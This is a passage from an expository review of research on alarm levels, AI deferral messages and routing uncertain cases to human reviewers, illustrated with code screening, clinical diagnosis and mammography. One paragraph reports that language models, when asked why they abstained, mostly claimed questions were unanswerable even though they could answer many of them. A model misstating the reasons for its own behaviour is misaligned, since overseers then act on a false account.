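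Designers often accept many false alarms because they consider a missed event worse. But operators who repeatedly get false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, measured this effect in a simulated chemical plant. In their first experiment, 56 students did some mental arithmetic to order chemicals while an alarm monitored containers of the finished product. They had five seconds to rework a container or let it pass, and they could not check whether an alarm was true. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. By the second half of the experiment, people responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and to almost all of them when 70% or 90% were.

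In the three groups where at most half of the alarms were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of them. This was sensible, because they lost the same number of points for either kind of mistake. Another 16 responded to some of the alarms, at a rate roughly equal to or somewhat higher than the share that were true. This strategy works badly because, if 30% of alarms are true, someone who responds to a random 30% of them is right 58% of the time, while someone who ignores every alarm is right 70% of the time.

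With the losses from the code-screening example, ignoring the alarms would be a serious mistake. If 16% of alarms are true, the average loss is 16 for clearing a flagged change, 8.4 for blocking it, and 2 for examining it.

In the second experiment, another 80 students could check the raw data for a container, which took about eight seconds away from their orders. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, people checked most of them and made the right decision on 98%. But in the groups where at most half of the alarms were true, they completed 60.5 orders on average, compared with 74.7 in the first experiment. People still checked most alarms when a check took about 14 seconds, but their behaviour depended on how much other work they had.

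### Adding a middle level

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm, which has one or more levels between silence and a full alarm. A busy operator can put off a mild warning and respond immediately to an urgent one. Colcombe (2006) describes their experiment in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into a Multi-Task Situations*. Participants performed a continuous tracking task, either easy or hard, while making diagnostic decisions with the help of an alarm. The alarm had either two levels or four: silence, "possible signal", "likely signal" and "urgent signal". The four-level alarm improved the decisions when tracking was hard and made no difference to the tracking. The experiment had only four participants, so it served more to demonstrate the idea than to test it.

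Likelihood alarms may help even when the workload isn't heavy. Bustamante (2005), in *Using Signal Detection Theory to Examine the Effects of Workload*, gave 30 students three tasks at once and varied how demanding they were. At every level of workload, the students responded to more of the true alarms with a likelihood alarm than with a binary one.

The largest gain comes from a simulated nuclear control room. In *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator*, Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues (2012) had 60 students control water flow and temperature on one screen while a second screen announced possible faults. The students could ignore an alert or acknowledge it, which opened the indicators they needed for a diagnosis. In the two-level system, half of the alarms were true. In the three-level system, 90% of alarms and 10% of warnings were true. At choosing which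 alerts to acknowledge for the first of two faults, students scored 0.92 with three levels and 0.47 with two, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

That contrast overstates the benefit of the middle level, because students with the binary alarm could not tell a true alarm from a false one until they opened the indicators, and so could hardly have scored above chance. Their final diagnoses of this fault were almost as good as those of students with the graded alarm (0.92 compared with 0.97). The gap was wider for the second fault (0.66 compared with 0.76), whose indicators could mislead when both faults occurred together. A graded alarm may therefore be more useful where the operator's other evidence is unreliable.

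A fairer comparison uses the same alerts in both versions. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) describes an earlier experiment by two of the three, with 60 people in the simulated chemical plant. The binary alarm sounded for 68 of every 100 containers, and 43% of its alarms were true. The three-level version split the same 68 alerts into 16 alarms (88% true) and 52 warnings (29% true). Without access to raw data, people responded to about 70% of the binary alarms. With three levels, they responded to 99% of the alarms and 31% of the warnings, made fewer mistakes overall and completed more orders.

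When people could check the raw data, both groups made equally few mistakes. The group with the binary alarm checked 92% of its alarms. The group with three levels also checked 92% of the warnings, but it checked only 37% of the full alarms, acted on the rest at once, and again completed more orders. This is the best evidence that a middle level can direct an operator's attention to the doubtful cases, as its designers intend.

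### Real events under a warning

Busy people may treat a warning as permission to carry on with something else. Wiczorek and colleagues tested the same binary and three-level alarms, plus a version with two kinds of warning, on 44 students who had no access to the raw data. In the added version, half of the amber warnings and 18% of the yellow ones were true. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty, and each version gave no alert for one of those. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the students' response counts, assuming the students could not tell true alerts from false ones.

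| Alarm | Alerts people responded to | Faulty containers passed despite an alert | Needless repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 38 of 68 alarms | about 13 | about 22 |
| Three levels | 16 of 16 alarms, 12 of 52 warnings | about 12 | about 11 |
| Four levels | 16 of 16 alarms, 12 of 18 amber warnings, 1 of 34 yellow warnings | about 9 | about 9 |

Students made significantly fewer needless repairs with three or four levels, but the number of faulty containers they missed did not differ significantly between the alarms. With three levels, about half of the faulty containers came with only a warning, and students let most of those pass, even though the researchers had told them how often each message was right. Publishing how often a mark is wrong therefore does not ensure that people act on it.

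The payment scheme again made it reasonable to ignore warnings, since it penalized both kinds of mistake equally and 71% of warnings were false. With the losses from code screening, an overseer who cannot examine a change should block it whenever the chance of harm is above about 9%, and the chance is higher than that even for yellow warnings. Responding to all 68 alerts would then produce a total loss of about 490, from one missed event and 39 needless responses, compared with about 1,360 for the students' behaviour with three levels.

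In the table of ten code changes, the indeterminate zone, from 2% to 80%, contains two of the four harmful changes. An overseer who came to read "indeterminate" as "probably nothing" would let both through, even though the system had marked them for examination.

### More levels or a better threshold

The students made fewer mistakes with four levels than with three, and Balaud and Manzey (2015) found the same with 48 participants in *The more the better?*. A fifth level brought no significant further gain. But the students with four levels responded to most amber warnings and almost no yellow ones, as if the alarm had only two levels, with the boundary between yellow and amber. The improvement might have come from that boundary rather than from the extra level.

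Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, tested this with 60 students in the same plant. They compared the three earlier alarms with a second binary alarm that sounded only where the four-level version would have shown amber or red. About 69% of its alarms were true. Everyone who used it responded to all its alarms and to nothing else. These participants missed fewer faulty containers than any other group, although the alarm stayed silent on about 7 of the 30. They were also the best at telling faulty containers from sound ones. On that measure, users of the four-level alarm did significantly better than users of the ordinary binary alarm, but users of the three-level alarm did not.

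So the position of a threshold can matter more than the number of thresholds, and position also mattered for the loan specialists. The best position depends on how people respond as well as on the losses. With the losses from code screening, the stricter binary alarm would produce a loss of about 810, well below the 1,360 from the neglected warnings but above the 490 from a low-threshold alarm that people always obeyed. Designers may do best to leave out weak alerts if they expect operators to ignore them, but should keep them if they can get operators to respond.

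### When the operator can see the evidence

Pilots watching air traffic did better with more false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* describes two 2007 experiments by Wickens and Colcombe, each with 12 student pilots. The pilots kept a cursor on target with a joystick, to simulate flying, while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would come within three miles. An alarm with two or three levels helped them, but they could always see the traffic themselves.

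Three alarm levels did not generally improve detection or response time in either experiment. In the first, tracking error was about 7% larger with three levels than with two. In the second, detection was worse with three levels when tracking was hard. The middle level covered aircraft that would pass at three or four miles, about half of which were real conflicts. These aircraft were also the hardest to judge by eye, so pilots probably learned little from the message that they could not already see.

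The second experiment used a lower threshold, so the two-level alarm missed 4 conflicts and gave 16 false alarms per 80 aircraft, instead of 10 of each. The pilots' average detection score (d′, where zero is chance and higher is better) rose from 1.89 to 3.38, although the alarm itself was hardly more accurate. The pilots could dismiss a false alarm by looking at the traffic, whereas the students in the chemical plant could only obey or ignore it. Also, about 70% of the alarms were true, which is high enough for most people to keep responding. Wickens and Colcombe caution against much lower thresholds and could not fully explain so large an improvement. The effect on the pilots' other work is unclear, because they report that tracking improved with the lower threshold, but Colcombe's dissertation, which covers experiments of the same design, reports that more false alarms made tracking worse.

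In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) varied the system's accuracy instead of its threshold. Eighteen graduate students searched X-ray images of baggage for knives, guns and other forbidden items. Such items appeared in 30% of the images, and the students had nine seconds per image and no other task. Each student used both a binary alarm ("Danger" or "Safe") and a likelihood alarm that added "Warning" and "Possible safe". The system was right 70% of the time for six students, 80% for another six, and 90% for the remaining six.

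The two alarms did not differ significantly at 70% or 80%. At 90%, students reached a d′ of about 2.8 with the binary alarm but only 1.87 with the likelihood alarm, below the 2.56 the system would have achieved alone. Zhou suggests that graded messages give people useful information when a system is weak, but confuse them when they could do well by following it.

The doubtful messages alone can't easily account for the drop. A d′ of 1.87 means that about 17% of answers are wrong, if people err equally often on bags with and without a forbidden item. Only 16 of every 100 images came with "Warning" or "Possible safe". Someone who followed the firm messages and guessed at random on those 16 would have been wrong on only about 12% of all images. The doubtful messages may have led students to second-guess the firm ones too. However, there were only six people at that level of accuracy, so the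 size of the effect is very uncertain.

Someone who oversees code alongside other work, but can read the suspicious lines, is most like the people in the chemical plant who could check the raw data. For them, a middle level saved time without reducing mistakes. But real events are much rarer in code screening. If 1% of the containers had been faulty instead of 30%, only 14% of the alarms and 1% of the warnings from the same detector, with the same thresholds, would have been true. People would then have had good reason to distrust both. A designer therefore has to work out how many real events each level will contain at the rate expected in use, and may need a much more accurate detector before a middle level is worth an operator's attention.

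## How people judge a case after the system declines

When an "indeterminate" mark gets the overseer's attention, the overseer still has to decide the case. Premise 4 holds that they judge it at least as well as they would without the system. Estimates of how well people and AI systems perform together usually assume this. Researchers collect the system's answers and people's answers separately, then substitute the person's answer wherever the system would have deferred. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* that this method assumes people who know the system has withheld its answer judge the case as they would with no system at all. This neutrality assumption allows people to do worse on hard cases, unlike the assumption that reviewers are right on a fixed 90% of cases. It rules out only an effect from being told that the system declined.

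### Why a deferral is evidence

A deferral carries information about the case, because a system defers some kinds of cases more often than others. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10% of new scans, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. If the condition is as common in new scans as in the training scans, a deferral raises the chance of a collapsed lung from about 3% to between 12% and 16%. A radiologist who treated the deferral as uninformative would underestimate the risk.

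What a deferral implies about a case depends on the system's rule for deferring. If a system defers whenever a scan is blurred, a deferral probably gives no information about the lung. If a system reports every clear attack on a company's code and defers on everything else, a deferral is evidence against an attack. An overseer who doesn't know the rule may take "the model defers to you" to mean either that the system found something odd or that it found nothing.

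The message can also change how hard people work. Someone who learns that a case is difficult may look more closely, or may decide there is little point in trying if even the system failed.

### Wildlife photographs

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people to look for animals in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, where an animal may be camouflaged or far away. Each person judged 80 photographs that the system had deferred on. The researchers varied whether the display announced the deferral and whether it showed the system's prediction ("animal" or "no animal"), with 20 photographs per person under each of the four combinations. The two approximate figures in the table were calculated from the paper's reported averages.

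| | Prediction withheld | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral announced | 61.9% correct | about 59% correct |
| Deferral not announced | 58.4% correct | about 56.5% correct |

Telling people that the system had deferred raised their accuracy by 3 percentage points on average, and showing them its prediction lowered it by about 2.4 points. Both effects were statistically significant.

The prediction did harm because the photographs the system got wrong were also hard for people. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the system was right on exactly half. Where it was right, most people already agreed with it, and seeing the prediction alone raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points. Where it was wrong, people were close to guessing, and the prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points, to 41.9%. People were more likely to adopt the system's answer when they were unsure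 of their own.

It is less clear why the announcement helped. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people inferred that the photographs were hard and concentrated more, but they did not measure how long people spent on each one. They also didn't tell participants that the system had deferred on all 80. People may therefore have assumed that a photograph without the message was routine and judged it less carefully than they would have in a study without any AI. Everyone knew that an AI system was involved, so the experiment did not measure how people would have done without one. The result shows that announcing a deferral is better than concealing it, at least for these photographs, but testing premise 4 requires a comparison with people working without a system.

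Even with the best display, people were right only 61.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Volunteers who labelled the wider collection were right about 96% of the time, so applying that average to the deferred photographs would greatly overestimate accuracy, whichever message people saw. The researchers don't expect the pattern to hold for every dataset or level of expertise. The announcement also helped two wildlife experts who took the same survey, though showing them the prediction had somewhat different effects.

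The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) summarises a study by Hemmer and colleagues in which people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI delegated cases to them, whether or not they knew about the delegation. Choosing cases well can therefore help people even if they aren't told that the AI delegated them.

### Clinicians and missed treatments

Jabbour and colleagues measured how people judged cases without a system. They asked 259 clinicians, about a quarter of them physician assistants or nurse practitioners and most of the rest physicians, to judge patients who had been in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none, so the 45 patients made 135 separate diagnoses. The clinicians also chose treatments, which counted as correct if they matched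 the true diagnoses: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

Each clinician judged three patients alone and then six with an AI system that scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100. The researchers picked out 28 diagnoses on which the system was right only 10% of the time. For these, 125 clinicians saw the system's scores and 134 saw the message "the model defers to you". Both groups saw the scores for the other 107 diagnoses, where the system was right 91% of the time. The results for the 28 diagnoses, from the study's 2026 revision, were:

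| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Deferral message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment | 62% | 50%* | 55% |
| Needless treatment (false positives) | 40% | 55%* | 41% |
| Missed treatment (false negatives) | 31% | 41%* | 42%* |
| Correct diagnosis | 63% | 53%* | 62% |
| False diagnosis (false positives) | 28% | 44%* | 21% |
| Missed diagnosis (false negatives) | 39% | 44% | 46% |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the same measure without AI. False positives are shown as a share of patients without the condition, and false negatives as a share of patients with it. Each figure is estimated with a separate statistical model, so the accuracy in a column doesn't follow exactly from the two error rates.

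The wrong scores made treatment worse on all three measures. The deferral message prevented the increase in needless treatment, but missed treatment was still about as common as with the wrong scores. Correct treatment fell from 62% to 55% with the message. The fall was not significant, but the margin of error on the 55% runs from 40% to 69%, so the message may still have had an effect. The researchers compared each display only with the clinicians' unaided results, so it remains uncertain whether the message led to better treatment than the wrong scores.

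The results for diagnosis are more favourable to premise 4. Accuracy was almost the same with the message as without AI, and the rise in missed diagnoses could be due to chance. This deserves some weight because the researchers chose the sample size to measure diagnostic accuracy. Later papers sometimes omit the distinction between diagnosis and treatment. For example, *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) cites the study as showing that clinicians miss more diagnoses and treatments after a deferral than with no model, but only the result for treatments is statistically significant.

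An exploratory analysis suggests that experience with such tools may help. Among the 78 clinicians who had used them in practice, missed treatments rose from 35% without AI to 37% after a deferral, and correct treatments stayed at 61%. Among the 181 who had not, missed treatments rose from 30% to 43%, and correct treatments fell from 64% to 55%. The researchers didn't test these differences for significance. The experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, so experience with AI may not be the cause. The advantage is less clear for diagnosis, where missed conditions rose from 40% to 45% in the experienced group and from 39% to 47% in the other.

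The 28 diagnoses were about a fifth of the total. On the others, the clinicians gave the correct treatment 76% of the time with no AI, 81% in the group that saw every score and 83% in the group with deferrals. Weighting by the number of diagnoses gives an overall accuracy of about 73% with no AI, 75% with every score shown and 77% with deferrals. A system that defers can therefore improve decisions overall even if people do somewhat worse on the cases it leaves to them.

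### What the clinicians' experiment compared

This experiment gives withholding better conditions than it would have in a hospital, because the researchers decided which predictions to withhold by comparing them with the true diagnoses. A real system has to rely on its own uncertainty, so it would withhold more predictions that are right and show more that are wrong. Bondi and colleagues' system, which used its own confidence, was right on 58% of the photographs it deferred on, compared with 10% of the withheld diagnoses in this experiment.

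The scores in the comparison group were also not calibrated probabilities. Selecting cases by their errors makes even a good system look badly calibrated. If a calibrated system gives 100 code changes a 20% chance of harm and 20 of them are harmful, an experimenter who shows overseers only those 20 will make the system seem wrong every time. The researchers had also rescaled the model's output so that 50 separated positive from negative answers for all three diagnoses, so a score of 50 did not mean a 50% probability. The experiment compares a deferral with a misleading score, so it does not show how the clinicians would have done with calibrated probabilities for all the diagnoses.

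The order of the cases is another weakness. Every clinician judged the three patients without AI first, so if clinicians became tired or less thorough during the survey, which typically took about 20 minutes, this would look like an effect of the later displays. The comparison between the wrong scores and the message doesn't have this problem, because the survey randomly assigned clinicians to see one or the other. But Premise 4 relies on the comparison with no AI, which does have it.

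### Whether silence looks like a "no"

Clinicians saw the three diagnoses side by side. If the system scored heart failure at 85 and COPD at 20 but deferred on pneumonia, a clinician might conclude that heart failure explained the symptoms and that the system had found no sign of pneumonia. Jabbour and colleagues tried to prevent this reading by requiring clinicians in the deferral group to choose, before going on, the statement that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The researchers suggest that some may have read the message as a "no" anyway, or that the diagnoses with scores came to mind more easily. The people looking for animals had only one question per photograph, so neither problem could arise for them.

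If clinicians took the message as a "no", they should have missed more conditions and made fewer false diagnoses. Missed diagnoses rose by 7 points and false ones fell by 7, which fits this explanation well. The explanation doesn't account for the treatment results, since missed treatments rose by 11 points but needless ones did not fall. All these estimates are imprecise, so the explanation is plausible but far from established.

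Clinicians would have been wrong to take a deferral as a "no". Always giving the more common answer would have been right for 68% of the 135 diagnoses but for only 53.5% of the 28 withheld ones. If the more common answer overall was that the patient did not have the condition, then the condition was present for about a third of all the diagnoses and about half of the withheld ones. A clinician who understood how the system deferred should have thought the condition more likely when it did.

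Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the message made cases seem harder. Clinicians rated their difficulty 1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without AI. This may have led them to reason more slowly and deliberately, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. Bondi and colleagues used almost the same idea to explain why people did better after a deferral. Extra effort may help people spot a hidden animal but make their diagnoses worse. Because the explanation fits either result, it needs direct evidence, such as the time people spend on each case.

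The rise in missed treatments affects where a designer should put the thresholds. With the losses from the code-screening example, if the overseer never errs, examining a change is worthwhile when its chance of harm is between 2% and 80%. If overseers erred as often as the clinicians did alone, missing 31% of harmful changes and blocking 40% of harmless ones, the range would shrink to between about 8% and 11%. If they erred as often as the clinicians did after a deferral, missing 42% and blocking 41%, examining a change would not be worthwhile at any probability. Overseers of code may be much more accurate than clinicians on these difficult diagnoses. Still, a designer who measures their errors before introducing the message may make the undecided zone too wide.

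### Effects on later cases

A deferral can also change how people judge the cases that follow. *Should I stay or should I show?* presents a method that learns when to show people supporting information. The method avoids part of the neutrality assumption by using decisions that people actually made with and without that information, but it still assumes that each decision depends only on what was shown for that case. Two recent experiments suggest that a decision can also depend on what the system withholds in other cases.

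Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. A system had deferred on all of the images. The share of smooth galaxies was 50% in one group, 10% in another, and 90% in the third. People correctly classified 72% of the smooth galaxies in the 50% group, 79% in the 10% group, and 62% in the 90% group. They also did worse on galaxies that were not smooth when those were in the majority. The researchers had not told them what mix to expect and gave no feedback. In an exploratory analysis, people in the unbalanced groups were more likely to switch wrongly after a long run of identical answers, which suggests that they expected a more even mix.

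Unbalanced sets are likely in practice, since deferral methods tend to pick out the kinds of cases that are rare in their training data. If 90% of the code changes that reach an overseer are harmless, this result suggests that the overseer would wrongly suspect some of them. Studies of visual search, such as baggage screening, suggest instead that people will miss the rare dangerous items. A designer can't tell in advance which error will be more common and would have to measure both.

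*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an AI resumes giving advice after withholding it. In a preregistered experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. One group received AI advice every time. The other group read in advance that the AI would advise only when it judged that its advice would help, and twice saw the message "No advice available". The AI in fact withheld advice at random. On the last two decisions, both groups received good advice.

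Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills most highly, 53.3% of those who had experienced abstention switched to the recommended option, compared with 38.2% of those who had always received advice. Among the others, the shares were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of abstention differed significantly between the two groups. It depended on how skilled people thought they were, since their actual accuracy did not predict how they responded.

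Self-rated experts who received advice every time became less willing to follow it, while those whose AI sometimes abstained did not become keener on advice. The researchers think that abstention spared the experts some of the effort of comparing the advice with their own judgment, and these experts did report a lower mental burden. But they estimate that this accounts for only about 2.3 points of the roughly 15-point increase. The experiment measured how people responded to later advice, so its results don't show how well they judged the decisions on which the AI gave none. It supports a benefit of abstention that simulations leave out, mainly for experienced overseers who might otherwise start ignoring the AI's advice.

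### Training, wording and reasons

Jabbour and colleagues recommend more training so that clinicians keep considering a condition after the system defers on it. Their knowledge check shows that answering one question correctly beforehand may not be enough. A more demanding form of training would have clinicians practice on deferred cases and see the true diagnosis after each one. The exploratory result for clinicians with AI experience gives some reason to expect this training to help, but the experiment did not test it.

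The message could also include why the system deferred and how often the condition turns out to be present, which "The model defers to you" leaves out. A hospital with records of earlier deferrals could write, "The model is unreliable for this diagnosis. About half of the patients on whom it deferred had the condition." This would discourage clinicians from reading silence as a "no" and give them a rough probability to start from. Pesenti and colleagues similarly suggest warning people that the deferred cases may be mostly of one kind. The experiments described here tested neither message. They compared showing a message with showing none, and didn't compare different wordings.

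Studies of language models that decline to answer have mostly measured how users feel about it or how far they rely on the model. Wolczynski and colleagues summarise earlier work in which users disliked safety refusals and often found them frustrating. They also cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which first-person expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", could reduce people's overreliance on a model when they were looking up information. This is an encouraging sign that automation bias can be reduced, but a hedged answer still gives the user something to check, whereas a plain "I don't know" leaves them to find the answer elsewhere. Lower reliance on the model also doesn't guarantee that the user's own answer is better.

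A stated reason for declining could help an overseer decide what to do next if it is true, but a language model may give the wrong one. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) retested models on questions for which they had chosen "Unknown" when the prompt offered it. Without that option, they got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. But when asked whether they had abstained because of their own limits or because the question could not be answered, they said it could not be answered in at least 94.6% of cases. An overseer who relied on that answer might request more evidence or close the case even though the existing evidence was enough. A reason that a program can verify, such as a scanner's failure to parse a file, is safer to rely on than a model's explanation of why it abstained.

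A system can also show its uncertain estimate together with the deferral. In the wildlife experiment, people who saw both did about 3 points worse than people who saw only the deferral. But the estimate was only "animal" or "no animal", with no indication of how likely it was to be right. In the fact-checking experiment, showing people calibrated probabilities for the statements left to them made almost no difference to their accuracy. The case for hiding the estimate is therefore much stronger when it is a plain answer than when it is a calibrated probability.

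When the indeterminate zone is as wide as the one for code screening, a calibrated probability also helps overseers choose which cases to examine first. The display could let them request the estimate. In the user studies for *Should I stay or should I show?*, people seem to have followed a model's prediction more often when they had requested it than when it appeared automatically. Clinicians who see several diagnoses at once might also read a blank next to pneumonia as a "no", and a calibrated "45%" would prevent that.

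## When the zone decides which cases a person sees

In most of the experiments so far, people judged every case, and a zone was a message that could change how they judged it. A zone can also be used to route cases, so that the system settles the clear ones itself and sends only the undecided ones to a person. The best policy in the fact-checking experiment worked this way.

A routing rule needs a threshold whether or not the system displays probabilities. If a company has 10,000 code changes a day and enough people to read about a thousand of them, it needs a rule for choosing which ones they read. Harrell's advice to leave the threshold to the person deciding can't apply case by case, because that person never sees most of the cases. Someone has to set the threshold in advance, but it is still an open question whether the reviewer should also see the probability.

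### Learning to defer

The simplest routing rule sends a case to a person whenever the system's confidence is below a fixed threshold. This ignores how good the person is at that kind of case. Learning to defer compares the two. Nalisnick and colleagues give the best rule when all mistakes are equally bad: defer if the person is more likely to be right on this case than the system's likeliest answer is. Four code changes show how this differs from a plain threshold of 80%:

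| Change | System's chance of being right | Reviewer's chance of being right | Plain threshold | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | reviewer | system |
| B | 70% | 95% | reviewer | reviewer |
| C | 90% | 99% | system | reviewer |
| D | 95% | 80% | system | system |

Both rules send two changes to the reviewer, but the average error rate is 15% with the plain threshold and about 10% with learning to defer. The threshold sends the reviewer change A, where the reviewer does worse than the system, and leaves change C to the system, though the reviewer would have caught most of the errors there. If a review is 10% as bad as a mistake, only change B is worth deferring, because the reviewer lowers the chance of a mistake on C by only 9 percentage points.

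The hard part is estimating the reviewer's chance of being right. One approach, which *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) uses as a baseline, trains a model to predict the expert's confidence and defers when the predicted confidence exceeds the system's own. This training needs records of how experts performed on many past cases, and *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) points out that most earlier work assumes these are easy to get. The records may also mislead, because people can judge a case differently when they know the system has deferred.

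Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the part of the system that chooses who decides must be calibrated finely enough to find the cases where the person is better and those where the system is, and that it can't be if the person relies on information the system doesn't have. Suppose a reviewer knows the programmers behind half of all changes, and is right on 95% of those changes and 70% of the rest. The system is right on 85% of both groups and can't tell which programmers the reviewer knows. On average the reviewer is right 82.5% of the time, so the system decides every case itself and gets 85% right. Sending the reviewer only the changes by programmers they know would raise the share of correct decisions to 90%. A company could get some of that gain by letting reviewers claim cases. For example, a reviewer who knows that a programmer's laptop was stolen could claim all of that programmer's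 changes.

### What the reviewer should see

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) treats who handles a case and what information they receive as linked decisions. For each expert, the system finds the source of advice, or no advice, that gives the lowest expected loss, including any fee. It then compares the experts, each with their best option.

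The system's own probability could be one such source. Suppose a junior reviewer makes mistakes on 20% of one kind of change without the probability and 12% with it, while a senior reviewer makes mistakes on 10% either way. If a mistake counts as a loss of 1, the junior's time as 0.02 and the senior's as 0.05, the senior is the better choice without the probability (an expected loss of 0.15 against 0.22). With it, the junior is slightly better, at 0.14. Montreuil and colleagues tested their method on retrieved evidence and on buying extra data about a case, so an organisation would have to measure whether a displayed probability helps its own reviewers this much.

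Even a probability that improves no single judgment can still help reviewers with more cases than time decide which to read first.

### Sixty hours of review a day

Suppose 12% of the company's 10,000 daily changes are indeterminate and each takes three minutes to read. Reading all 1,200 would take ten people six hours each day, or 60 hours in total.

Then the programmers adopt a new coding assistant whose changes are unlike those the system has processed before, and the indeterminate share doubles to 24%. The same ten people now have 120 hours of work a day. If they still spend three minutes on each change, they leave 1,200 unread each day, and after five days the backlog is 6,000 changes, or 300 hours of work. To keep up, they can spend only 90 seconds on each change. If the company approves the overflow unread, it releases changes that the system marked indeterminate.

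Narrowing the zone is usually better than any of these. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models a system in which a language model passes queries to a queue of experts. Deferring a query incurs a loss itself and also makes later queries wait, so the longer the queue, the more doubtful an answer has to be before it is worth deferring. With the losses from the code-screening example, a backlog that raises the effective loss from an examination from 2 to 5 narrows the zone from 2–80% to 5–50%. A company that has kept the probabilities can make this change at once. In tests on medical questions, taking the queue into account became essential once experts worked too slowly to clear each deferred query before the next round.

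In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) look for the pair of thresholds that makes the best use of a fixed review budget. People should review the cases with probabilities closest to 50% if the goal is to make as many correct decisions as possible, the probabilities are calibrated, and the reviewers never err. That advice fails when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. In the earlier example with time for only three examinations, it gives an expected loss of 26.5, compared with 17.5 for the best choice and slightly less than 26.5 for picking three cases at random.

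The company can at least see that something has changed when the indeterminate share suddenly rises. A system that stays confident on data it can no longer predict well is more dangerous. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) includes a test that split film ratings by time and measured confidence by the number of past observations. Raising the confidence threshold should make the remaining predictions more accurate, but it failed to do so as often as abstaining at random did. A large number of past observations can still describe tastes that people no longer have. Confidence measures that accounted for how recent the data were, or for disagreement among several models, did better but did not fully solve the problem.

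Learning to defer is vulnerable too, since a change in the data can make the estimates for both the system and the person unreliable. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues propose switching to a different deferral policy when the system's estimates are uncertain, and report better results than existing methods in fraud detection.

Routing also hides the evidence that would reveal such a failure. Saketos and colleagues assume that the correct answer becomes known only for cases an expert has reviewed. If a system overestimates its accuracy at one level of confidence, it stops deferring those cases, and the error is never discovered. Their algorithm therefore starts with the most pessimistic estimate for every level and defers cases until the reviews justify a higher one. But it also assumes that accuracy at each level stays constant. To detect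 a later shift in accuracy, the company has to keep reviewing a random sample of the changes that the system clears by itself.

### Breast cancer screening in Germany

The largest studies of zones in real use come from breast cancer screening. In Germany and Sweden, two radiologists normally read every woman's mammograms, and more than 99% of the women do not have cancer.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the German study, PRAIM, which covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The AI system gave each examination a score from 0 to 1, and two thresholds divided the scores into three zones. The system tagged 56.7% of examinations as "normal". For the most suspicious 1.5%, it prepared a "safety net" alert, which appeared only if a radiologist had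 first judged the examination unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The remaining 42% or so had no tag and were in practice an abstention zone.

Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (margin of error 5.7% to 30.8%). With AI, they recalled slightly fewer women for further tests, though the difference could be due to chance. The safety net accounts for much of the benefit. It alerted radiologists 2,233 times, and they accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

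Two radiologists still read each of these examinations, so the zones informed radiologists but did not decide who read what. The zones did affect reading time, which had a median of 16 seconds for examinations tagged "normal", 30 seconds for untagged ones and 99 seconds for those with a safety-net alert. Faster reading is the intended benefit, but it might also mean that radiologists miss cancers in examinations tagged "normal". In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations with that tag. In the control group, where the system computed the tags but nobody used the AI viewer to submit a report, they found 25 among 107,164, which is almost twice the rate. With so few cancers, chance could explain the difference, and so could the way radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI.

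The main weakness of the study by Eisemann and colleagues is that radiologists could see the "normal" tag in their worklist before deciding which software to use. Some read the examinations tagged normal with AI, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The researchers had to change their planned analysis to correct for this. Their results held up under many alternative corrections, but a randomized trial would not have needed this kind of correction.

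They also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal". The reading workload would have fallen by 56.7%, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. This is the study's only evidence on routing, and it is hypothetical. The calculation includes the cancers that radiologists found in examinations tagged "normal", but not those that both the system and the radiologists missed. Only later follow-up can reveal those.

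### A randomized trial in Sweden

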